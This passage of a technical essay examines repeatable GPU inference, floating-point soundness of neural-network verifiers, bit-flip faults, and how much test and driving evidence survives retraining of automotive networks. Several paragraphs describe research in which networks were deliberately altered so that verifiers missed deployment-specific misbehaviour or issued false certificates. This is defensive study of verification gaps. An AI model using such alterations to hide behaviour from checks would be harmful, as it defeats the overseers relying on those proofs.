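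The choice of software library also affects whether results repeat. A library contains many versions of the same multiplication, called kernels, and selects one according to the processor and the size of the task. Some software runs a quick speed test on the local machine and keeps the fastest version. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same speed test on three types of NVIDIA GPU for nine sizes of multiplication. The test produced the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of the nine sizes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the outcome for one size, because the fastest versions were nearly equal in speed. A workshop that reinstalls such software could therefore change a frozen network's outputs without changing its weights.

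Most of a modern GPU's advertised speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers. Cooper and colleagues explain that these circuits depart from the usual rounding standard and behave differently from one generation to the next, and that NVIDIA does not officially document this behaviour.

### Eighty answers to one question

Differences in the last digit can change which output is chosen when two possible outputs score almost the same. Thinking Machines gave a large language model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both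 are correct, but a language model continues from the text it has already produced, so an early difference can change the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after the company improved one of the kernels.

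A network that looks for obstacles in single images does not take its earlier output as input, so a small rounding difference usually stays small. It can still change a decision when a score is close to a threshold, as with the car that brakes when a score reaches 0.5. More precise arithmetic makes this rarer but never rules it out. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates for the next token at 2.6 million points in generated text. The share of points with a gap below a given small size was roughly proportional to that size. Cutting the rounding error to a tenth therefore gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, however small the error already is.

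### Deterministic modes in 2026

Two widely used programs for running language models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable results as an option. According to vLLM's *batch invariance*, its deterministic mode works on several families of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. SGLang's developers had the same problem of results varying between runs, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies changing batch sizes as the largest cause.

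The slowdown can be much larger than in Thinking Machines' test. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed one step of text generation for 32 requests, which took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Over whole workloads, the batch-invariant kernels cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. CoRun uses the standard kernels and keeps the size of the task constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then fills every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. The same step takes 32.6 milliseconds this way.

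Another method is to generate text quickly, check it at intervals against a deterministic rerun, and redo any part that differs. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that only the requests that need repeatable answers then incur the extra computation. This suits a data centre better than a car, because a planner that sometimes has to redo its work may finish late. The method therefore makes outputs identical but sacrifices deterministic timing.

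Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only on the same hardware with the same software. That is enough for a fleet of cars with the same computer, but not for comparing the car with a different computer on the test bench. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that changing the type or number of GPUs could change a model's answers significantly. Cooper and colleagues report that such changes moved accuracy on one mathematics test by up to 9%.

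Cooper and colleagues tried to make different types of GPU produce the same results. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the text differed between at least two of three GPU types on 31% to 100% of test problems, depending on the model and the test. Their system, ReproFuse, avoids tensor cores for the network's main multiplications and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the task. It removed the differences in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still differed because of a tie between two tokens and a part of the calculation that ReproFuse does not control. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method.

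If the approach also worked on automotive chips, a carmaker could switch processors and still compare a network's outputs with the stored ones bit for bit.

The software for Llama 3.2, one of the models in the experiment, inserts the current date into every prompt. When test runs continued past midnight, results for up to 37.6% of the problems seemed to differ between GPUs, but only the date in the prompts had changed. Engineers who want to replay a failure also have to log hidden inputs like this.

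### Integers and fixed schedules

Integer arithmetic is a simpler solution, because a computer can add whole numbers exactly in any order as long as the total fits. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 such products. The batch size and the number of cores then no longer affect the result. Some perception systems already use integer arithmetic. Daedalean, a Swiss developer of vision systems for aircraft, needed two to five trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for each camera, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024).

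Many systems store a language model's weights as 4-bit integers to save memory but convert them to floating point before multiplying, so the result still depends on the order of the additions. The 3-bit and 6-bit weights on the HC1 chip therefore don't establish that its sums are exact. An assessor has to ask which number format the chip uses for the additions.

Engineers can also fix the order of floating-point additions in advance. On some chips, including NVIDIA's LPU, the compiler (the program that translates a network into machine instructions) schedules the work before the chip runs it. If the schedule covers every addition, it fixes the rounding along with the timing. A new compiler version may produce a different schedule, so engineers have to freeze the compiled program as well as the weights.

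Daedalean preferred field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure, to GPUs. GPUs assign work to their cores while running and may change speed with temperature. Two GPUs sold as the same product can have different defective regions switched off, which alters their timing. One AMD model contained about 650 kilobytes of undisclosed control code. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements but still could not get the information it needed. This is one small customer's experience, and much of it concerns timing rather than the output bits, but a verifier needs the same kind of disclosure.

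### Proofs about the ideal network

Suppose a safety property requires the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 to be at least 0.5. In exact arithmetic the sum is 1, so the ideal network satisfies the property. A chip that adds from left to right in single precision gets 0, so the property fails there.

A verifier can allow for rounding by calculating a lower and an upper bound at each step, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. If it follows the chip's order, adding 1 to 2^24 gives a range from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2. Subtracting 2^24 leaves a range from 0 to 2, which includes the chip's answer, so the verifier correctly reports the property as unproved. If it instead subtracts first and then adds 1, no rounding occurs, so it gets exactly 1 and reports the property as proved, although the chip violates it.

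Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove in general that bounds are sound for the deployed network if they follow its order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and these are fixed and known. They also prove that if the order can vary or is unknown, bounds calculated for one order may exclude a result that the chip can produce. A verifier could in principle search for the order that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this search is itself NP-hard.

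Determinism therefore helps a proof in a way that freezing cannot, but only if engineers know how the chip calculates. A GPU might return the same bits every time and still be unsuitable for a proof, because the verifier cannot model an undocumented calculation. Badash and colleagues have worked out by experiment how three generations of NVIDIA's tensor cores calculate, and can simulate them on an ordinary processor. ReproFuse avoids the problem for the multiplications it covers because it uses only standard arithmetic in a published order.

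Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. The verifiers included β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. The tests used versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that the researchers had altered to behave differently in different deployments. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the verifiers was sound for every deployment. All ten configurations caught the easiest alteration involving the order of addition, but all ten missed the hardest of these and the one involving precision.

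The test is better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary training, because somebody had to alter the weights on purpose. The hardest alteration involving order did not cause misbehaviour in any of the eight real set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried. But carmakers do buy networks from suppliers, and freezing the weights of a sabotaged network would preserve the sabotage.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

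One response is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the ideal function. A C program can specify the number format and the order of each operation, and general software verifiers can already analyze such programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this can catch. SoftSign, a function some networks use, is *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which never falls as *x* rises. In single precision, though, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger *x*.

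Tools for checking neural-network code are not yet good enough for whole networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of code, the largest with 170,000 weights. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time, though the tools have generally improved over the years.

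Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead calculates how much rounding could matter and adds it as a safety margin. Let *m* be the lead of a classifier's top answer over a rival, *ε* the largest change allowed in the image, and *L* the most that the lead can change per unit of change in the image. In exact arithmetic, the answer is safe against that rival if *m* > *Lε*. Murray requires

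*m* > *Lε* + *E*,

where *E* is an upper limit on the effect of rounding.

The extra term reduces the share of images that can be certified, slightly on some tasks and sharply on others. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that Murray could certify fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. For small colour photographs, it fell from 46% to 19%, but rose to 33% when Murray measured some of the rounding error in a more precise run. Each check takes a few milliseconds. ERAN, an older verifier that allows for rounding, kept between 1% and 70% of its exact-arithmetic results on four of five image networks, even in a comparison that favoured it.

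Murray also searched for false certificates from a tool that ignores rounding in the network, and found none for three normally trained networks at the usual size of disturbance. After Murray altered the weights in a way that barely changed accuracy, 24 of the 9,549 certificates for digits were false, as were 7.9% of those for photographs. Like Szász and colleagues' results, these suggest that rounding is a minor source of error in normally trained networks but a serious vulnerability that a dishonest supplier could exploit.

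Allowing a margin for rounding error can make determinism unnecessary. When a computer adds *n* numbers, the total error is at most about *nu* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error of one operation. This textbook limit holds for any order of addition. The photograph network adds 3,072 input values. In single precision, *u* is 2^−24 and *nu* is about 0.0002, so a verifier can ignore the order. In half precision, a 16-bit format, *u* is 2^−11 and *nu* is 1.5, so the error limit is larger than the largest possible sum.

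Murray's program refuses the photograph network in half precision for this reason, and certifies no images for the other networks in that format. Knowing the exact order is therefore most valuable on chips that calculate with few digits, which are also the cheapest and fastest. (Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add them in 32 bits, which makes the limit far smaller, but the verifier has to know that they do.)

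A proof checker has confirmed Murray's mathematics, but nobody has proved that the Python program that issues the certificates implements it correctly.

### Exact proofs for quantised networks

A quantised network stores its numbers in a few bits, and if it also calculates in integers, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But rounding creates a different difficulty for verification. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU neuron's output follows one of two straight lines, whereas in a quantised network the chip rounds the output to the nearest permitted value, so its graph is a staircase. If a neuron has 16 possible values, a verifier that checks each one has 16 cases instead of two. Ten such neurons give about a trillion combinations instead of 1,024.

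In 2021, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and most experts think its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Engineers can face an easier problem, because the result covers specifications that can describe extremely long binary numbers in a few symbols. If a network uses ordinary 8-bit numbers and each input has a simple range, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, so the problem is in NP.

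Engineers can also get sound proofs without modeling the chip's rounding exactly. If a chip rounds each neuron's output to the nearest sixteenth, the error is at most 1/32. The verifier can widen each neuron's range by 1/32 on each side and otherwise treat the network's arithmetic as exact. The widened range always includes the chip's actual output, but the extra width builds up from layer to layer, so some true properties will remain unproved. Szász and colleagues mention arithmetic with this kind of limited rounding error as a promising way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

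### Flipped bits

All these proofs assume that the chip works. A random hardware fault can have a far larger effect than rounding, depending on which bit it hits. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in single precision, flipping its lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage. If the integers represent values from −1 to just under 1 in steps of 1/128, flipping the highest bit of 0.5 gives −0.5.

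In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan measured the effect of flipping bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. Flipping 13 bits chosen to do the most damage lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The same year, Hong and colleagues estimated that in networks with single-precision weights, 40 to 50% of the weights have a bit that can lower accuracy by more than 10% on its own, which means at least one bit in 80 can do so.

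A safety case can't rest on the small average effect of random flips. A 1% drop in accuracy means one more error in every 100 images, which is fifty times the failure budget of the airport sign detector. Engineers also can't learn much from an average about the rare flip that does great damage. They could try to prove that a network stays safe after any single flip, but they would need a separate proof for each flip. Each collision-avoidance network from the verification competition has 13,000 weights, or 416,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. At two seconds per proof, checking a single property for every flip would take almost ten days. Error-correcting memory is usually more practical.

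Bits can't flip in hard-wired weights, but manufacturing defects can still occur, and engineers can't correct them by reloading the weights. A chip with such a defect holds a different network from the other chips, even if it has the same label.

Hard-wiring the weights does not prevent faults in the rest of the chip. A flipped bit in an intermediate result usually spoils only one image, whereas a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every image until something corrects it. On HC1, bits can still flip in the rewritable memory for adapters and the current session. A multiplier or adder can fail briefly when the voltage drops, or permanently as it ages. If each hard-wired weight has its own circuit, a broken circuit may affect only that weight. A self-test with stored images would miss this fault if none of the images sends a signal through that part of the network. Hard-wiring also does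 not prevent problems outside the chip, such as a dirty lens or a loose camera.

Comparing two copies of the network can reveal many of the remaining faults inside the chip, but if healthy copies can round differently, the comparison will miss faults with equally small effects.

### A proof for a named chip

These results don't rule out a proof that holds on real hardware, and a chipmaker could try one now on a small network. A collision-avoidance network would be suitable, since verifiers can already handle its size and engineers can state how it should behave. The chipmaker would publish the order of operations and the rounding rules for one named chip. A verifier would follow them and produce a certificate for a separate program to check. Engineers would then run millions of inputs on several copies of the chip, at high and low temperatures, and compare every output bit with the published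 model. Even one unexplained difference would show that the model doesn't describe the chip accurately, so the proof wouldn't apply to it.

An FPGA or an integer-only chip would be the easiest hardware to test first. A GPU would be harder to test, but the result would be more informative because so many networks run on GPUs. Hard-wired weights still need a fault test. A laboratory could expose a hard-wired chip and an ordinary chip with error-correcting memory to the same particle beam and count the wrong outputs from each. If the counts were similar, hard-wiring would offer little more protection than the error-correcting memory carmakers can already buy.

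Better margins for rounding could also weaken the case for determinism. If a method like Murray's certified nearly as many images in 16-bit arithmetic as in exact arithmetic, without knowing the order of addition, engineers could prove properties of a frozen network even on chips whose results vary slightly between runs. They would no longer need repeatable results for the proof, but would still want them for replaying failures and detecting faults.

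## How much test evidence survives a change of weights

No verifier can prove that a camera network recognises pedestrians, so most of the evidence that it does comes from tests and driving. Engineers gather that evidence with one set of weights. If they change the weights, some of the evidence may still count. The most important disagreement between people who want to freeze a network and people who want to keep patching it is probably about how much.

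### Miles without a death

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*).

A system that fails more often than 3/*n* has less than a 5% chance of passing *n* tests without a failure. Engineers who see no failures in *n* tests can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The airport sign detector missed none of 15,000 signs, which puts the limit on its miss rate at two in 10,000. The rule also works for deterministic networks, because the situations they encounter vary.

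In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

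A large commercial fleet driving 10 million miles a month could reach the lowest of these totals in 27.5 months. But Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If the company releases new weights every two months and counts only the current release's miles, it never has more than 20 million. Driving that far without a death supports an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 10 million miles, which is about 14 times too high to show that the release is safe enough, even if it is.

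Freezing the weights for 27.5 months would solve this problem only if nobody died in that time. After a death, the company would need more miles. It would also want to correct the cause, and that correction would restart the mileage count.

### How far an old record can support a new version

A new release is seldom a completely new driver. IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider it reasonable to call this too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. They argue that the old record is still relevant, but that it is hard to decide how much to discount it.

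Their approach is Bayesian, so an assessor starts with a degree of confidence in the system and updates it as evidence arrives. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements about those probabilities. The assessor then calculates the result for the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statements.

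For a single version, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, and can justify nothing more. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to a car that is only just worse than a human, since that car is the hardest to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)),

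where *θ* is the initial confidence (0.9), *ε* is the very low death rate the company aimed for (one per 10 billion miles) and *p* is the human rate (rounded to one per 100 million). Confidence reaches 95% after about 75 million miles, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. With an initial confidence of 50%, it would take almost 300 million. The saving comes entirely from the confidence the assessor had before the car drove anywhere, and other evidence has to support that.

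Applying the old version's record to an updated version requires one more assumption, about how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses a strong form of this assumption, that the new version is at least as safe as the old with probability *φ*, however safe the old version really was. A long enough record for the old version then gives the new one a starting confidence close to *φ*, but no such record can raise that starting confidence above *φ*. Confidence then grows according to the same formula, with *φ* in place of *θ*.

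This helps the fleet that updates every two months, but only if *φ* is already high. To reach 95% within 20 million miles, the company must start out about 94% confident that the update did no harm.

That figure is hard to justify. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar past changes reduced reliability. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 6% of updates do harm takes 50 harmless updates in a row, or more than eight years at one every two months. The company would also have to know that each of the 50 was harmless, and it never has enough miles to establish that for deaths.

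The assumption is much easier to defend for some changes than for others. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only apply the brakes, and braking is always safe, the new car fails only where the old one also failed. Retraining does not guarantee this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues themselves caution that a change meant to improve performance does not necessarily improve safety.

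Under a slightly weaker assumption, a longer clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, but does not claim that this confidence would hold however safe the old one was. In one example from Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has driven 460 million miles without a death, then starts to fall. This happens because the assumption allows the new version to be worse exactly when the old one was extremely safe, and a very long clean record makes it likely that it was.

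Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using the assessor's belief about the old system as the starting belief about the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail once in a million demands or once in ten. If it passes 1,000 tests, the higher failure rate is practically ruled out. Now suppose the replacement would improve that higher rate to one failure in 1,000 demands and leave the lower rate unchanged. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing the same tests, so if the replacement passes them, the assessor should expect about one failure in 3,700 demands instead of one in a million.

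Freezing doesn't preserve all of the test evidence for a car either, because driving conditions can change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work, but the winter evidence would presumably count for even less if the software changed along with the season.

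### Updates and the monitor

A manufacturer might hope to avoid the problem by testing the network and its runtime monitor separately. If the network causes 100 dangerous situations per million km and the monitor handles 99% of them, one accident per million km remains. After an update, engineers would only have to measure the network's new rate of dangerous situations and multiply it by the monitor's 1% miss rate.

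Retraining the network can change the monitor's miss rate even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the network causes 100 dangerous situations and the monitor misses one, which leads to an accident. Retraining removes 70 situations that the monitor handled but creates 10 new ones, of which the monitor misses one. The network now causes only 40 dangerous situations, but there are two accidents instead of one. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved one network at several stages of its training, recorded its trips, and replayed them with a laser-based monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They found that more training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could make the car as a whole less safe even when the network's own driving became safer.

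The simulated car was primitive and crashed often, so the study shows that the effect can occur but does not measure how common it is in commercial cars. The result is still a good reason to retest the whole vehicle after an update.

### Waymo's pooled record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

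Waymo's pooled record also covers many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that research on features such as automatic emergency braking often pools cars from several manufacturers. To decide whether a release is safe, Waymo tests each candidate against separate criteria before deployment rather than relying on the pooled record.

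Waymo's crash rates indicate how much evidence a single release could provide on its own. The table gives the number of crashes to expect in 20 million miles. For human drivers, the figure for deaths uses the national rate from Kalra and Paddock.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo at its pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 75 | 13 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 4.2 | 0.2 |
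| Deaths | 0.2 | Too few miles to say |

Injury crashes are common enough that a release can be assessed without the old record. If an update doubled the rate, about 27 crashes would occur instead of 13, and chance would rarely produce that many. For serious injuries, 20 million miles without such a crash would be just enough to show that the release is better than human drivers (an upper limit of 0.15 per million miles, against 0.21 for humans). But it wouldn't be enough to rule out a doubling of Waymo's own low rate, and one release's record shows practically nothing about deaths.

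The main objection to pooling is that a long good record can hide a bad release. Suppose one release has three times the usual rate of injury crashes and the company withdraws it after 5 million miles. That release causes about seven more crashes than usual, on top of some 180, and raises the average from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. The school-bus violations, in which Waymo knew of no collisions, would not show up in this average.

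Outside researchers confirm the average reduction in crashes but are cautious about generalizing from it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS says its results apply only to the vehicles it studied. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

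Pooling is easier to defend when the data are used as evidence about how Waymo develops and tests its software. If that process often let dangerous releases through, the pooled average would probably be worse. This supports a fairly high *φ* for the next release, as long as Waymo keeps making the same kind of change in the same way. A switch to a new network design would weaken the argument considerably.

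A company can also limit the harm while evidence builds up. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a service in steps, each justified by the safe operation before it. For instance, after *n* miles without a death, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3 on the expected number of deaths in the next *n*/10 miles. If the company changes the weights, it has to go back close to the first step, unless it can argue that the old miles still count.

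### Errors that an update introduces

A change to one weight affects nearly every input that reaches it, so retraining rarely changes only the cases that engineers meant to change. Average accuracy doesn't show how many other cases changed. If a network's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, the update may have corrected 1% of cases and broken none, or it may have corrected 4% and broken 3% that the old version got right. In the second case, three-quarters of the new version's errors are new.

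Researchers call these new errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, introduced the usual measure, the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common in language networks, even after the slightest changes to the training process. The straightforward way to add data is to train again on the old and new data together, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that this produces many negative flips.

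The rate can be very high on a single task. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, to tell prime numbers from other numbers. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so at least 33% of the answers went from right to wrong. This is an extreme case. An older model improved on the same task over the same period, and an average over many tasks would have hidden both changes.

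Negative flips remain a problem for developers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that they are most likely when an update adds new categories, such as when a carmaker teaches its network to recognise cargo bicycles. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also measure negative flips in new versions of language models and in training that adapts a model to people's preferences. Counting flips can miss some damage. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an updated network may still classify a picture correctly but become easier to fool with a small change to the picture.

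Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one's answers as well as to give correct ones, or by combining several networks. Reducing flips usually involves a trade-off. The 2025 method protects the old categories by preserving the margin between their scores and those of other answers, but this may make the network learn the new categories less well.

A more cautious update does not change the old answers and only teaches the system when to withhold them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* does this for a model that answers questions about images, and sets a threshold to limit how many correct answers it withholds. In a vehicle, the equivalent would be a frozen network with a trainable add-on that can only hand over to the fallback controller. Such an update cannot introduce a new wrong answer, so the strong assumption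 about *φ* would be plausible as long as handing over is safe, which is more likely for the warehouse truck than for a car on a motorway.

### Comparing the old and new versions directly

Engineers can also run both versions on the same inputs before release. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a test that checks each group of inputs separately, such as night scenes or snow-covered signs, and keeps the old version if the new one fails. For each group, the new version passes if

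*D* − *W*√(ln(1/*η*)/(2*n*)) ≥ −*t*,

where *D* is the measured improvement, *W* is the width of the range of possible differences, *n* is the number of examples, *η* is the accepted chance of a wrong pass and *t* is the largest acceptable loss.

If each answer is either right or wrong, *W* is 2. Suppose the two versions do equally well in the test, and *η* is 5%. Ruling out a loss of one percentage point then takes about 60,000 examples per group, so the test is practical for ordinary accuracy. Ruling out a loss of two in 10,000, the airport detector's whole budget, takes about 150 million examples per group, which makes the test impractical for rare failures.

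Counting negative flips takes far less work if there are none. If 15,000 fresh examples produce no negative flips, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the update breaks fewer than two cases in 10,000. People need to check only the examples on which the two versions disagree, and with deterministic inference, every disagreement comes from the new weights.

In principle, replaying old logs through the new network could keep much of a driving record useful as evidence. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of failures the change introduces. Suppose a company has logged 275 million miles without a death, replays them all through the new network, and finds no decision that would have caused one. Each of the two rates is then below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, so their sum is below 2.18 with at least 90% confidence. That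 upper bound is twice the human rate, compared with 14 times the human rate for a release that relies only on its own 20 million miles.

The practical obstacles are serious. The company would have to store an enormous amount of sensor data. A log records only what happened while the old version was driving, so engineers have to simulate everything after the point where the new version would have steered differently. They also can't use the logs to train or select the new version. If they correct a candidate after seeing its results, they need a fresh sample, because the calculation no longer holds when they retest on the same data.

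A company that reuses test data may accept an update that only looks like an improvement. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a gate to block such updates and measures how many still get through. Its evidence covers only data in tables, such as clinical records, and small networks at most, so a carmaker could not yet rely on the gate.

### Repairs with guarantees

Some repair methods come with a proof of what they change. They rely on the fact that a ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. For example, the two-neuron network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) equals *x* for positive inputs and −*x* for negative ones.

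In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced a method that can correct chosen errors with certainty. It uses the original weights to determine which neurons are active, and a second copy of the weights, with one layer changed, to calculate the output. For any input, the output then depends linearly on the changed weights. A standard optimisation program can therefore find the smallest change that corrects every listed input, or show that no change to that layer can correct them all. Inputs not on the list may still get new answers, including wrong ones.

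Fu and Li addressed this side effect in 2022 with a method that adds a small patch, which acts only on the linear piece around each faulty input and a thin margin beside it. The network behaves as before almost everywhere else, so nearly all the old test evidence remains valid.

A repair this narrow also fixes very little. If the network missed a pedestrian in a bulky costume, the patch corrects that image and its close neighbours, but the same person photographed a second later may lie on another piece. Nobody can specify costumes in general, so engineers would have to train on more examples and would lose the guarantee. Narrow repairs are more useful for networks that read a few physical quantities, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers can state exactly which inputs need a different answer.

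### Reusing a proof

A formal safety proof can survive a small change of weights if the proven bound left a margin below the safety limit. The two-neuron network's output was safe up to 1.5, and the verifier proved that it never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose retraining raises the weight on the first neuron from 1 to 1.2. The output can rise by at most 0.2, so it never exceeds 1.2 and nobody has to repeat the proof. In a deep network, the effect of a small change can grow from layer to layer, so the bound on that effect may soon exceed the margin.

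Even when the old proof fails, its structure can speed up a new one. A verifier spends much of its time working out how to split the inputs, and a slightly altered network often needs similar splits. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues tested small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, and showed that starting from the old splits made verification about 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for collision-avoidance networks. This would save useful time for a manufacturer that updates often, but only on properties that verifiers could already handle.

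### Crash data by release

Companies could largely settle the dispute about how much evidence survives by publishing their failures for each release. US rules already require them to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but Consumer Reports (2026) objects that they are allowed to withhold as confidential the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its ODD, and the description of the crash. The data also lack mileage figures. When NHTSA first published the data, it explained that manufacturers had these figures but did not report them.

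Waymo could fill the gap most easily, because it already publishes its mileage by city and a case number for every crash. It would only have to add a release label to both, which could be an arbitrary letter. At Waymo's current rate, a release that drives 20 million miles should have about 13 injury crashes. If all releases were equally safe, nearly three-quarters of them would have between 10 and 17. Counts close to this pattern would justify pooling miles across releases and using a high *φ*. If some releases had 5 and others 30 after adjusting for season and location, old miles would be weak evidence about new weights. A company that found a good release would then have a strong reason to freeze it.

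A direct comparison would be even more convincing. A company whose cars drive 10 million miles a month could keep half its cars in each city on the old release and move the other half to the new one for four months. Each half would drive 20 million miles in the same weather and traffic, enough to notice a doubling of injury crashes. The company might object to leaving half its fleet with flaws it knows how to fix. Even this experiment would be far too small to compare deaths, so an assessor would have to decide whether a release that causes no more injuries can be presumed to cause no more deaths.

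## Whether a generative model can be given an operating domain

Test evidence is weak outside the conditions in which engineers gathered it, so a safety case covers only a stated operational design domain (ODD). This works well when a few measurable quantities describe every input the network can receive. Defining an ODD is much harder for a generative model, which may accept any sentence even when its weights are frozen, and may produce almost any answer.

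### The argument from an ODD

Engineers list the conditions in which the system may operate, then show that their data and tests cover them. The system must also detect when it is leaving those conditions and respond safely.

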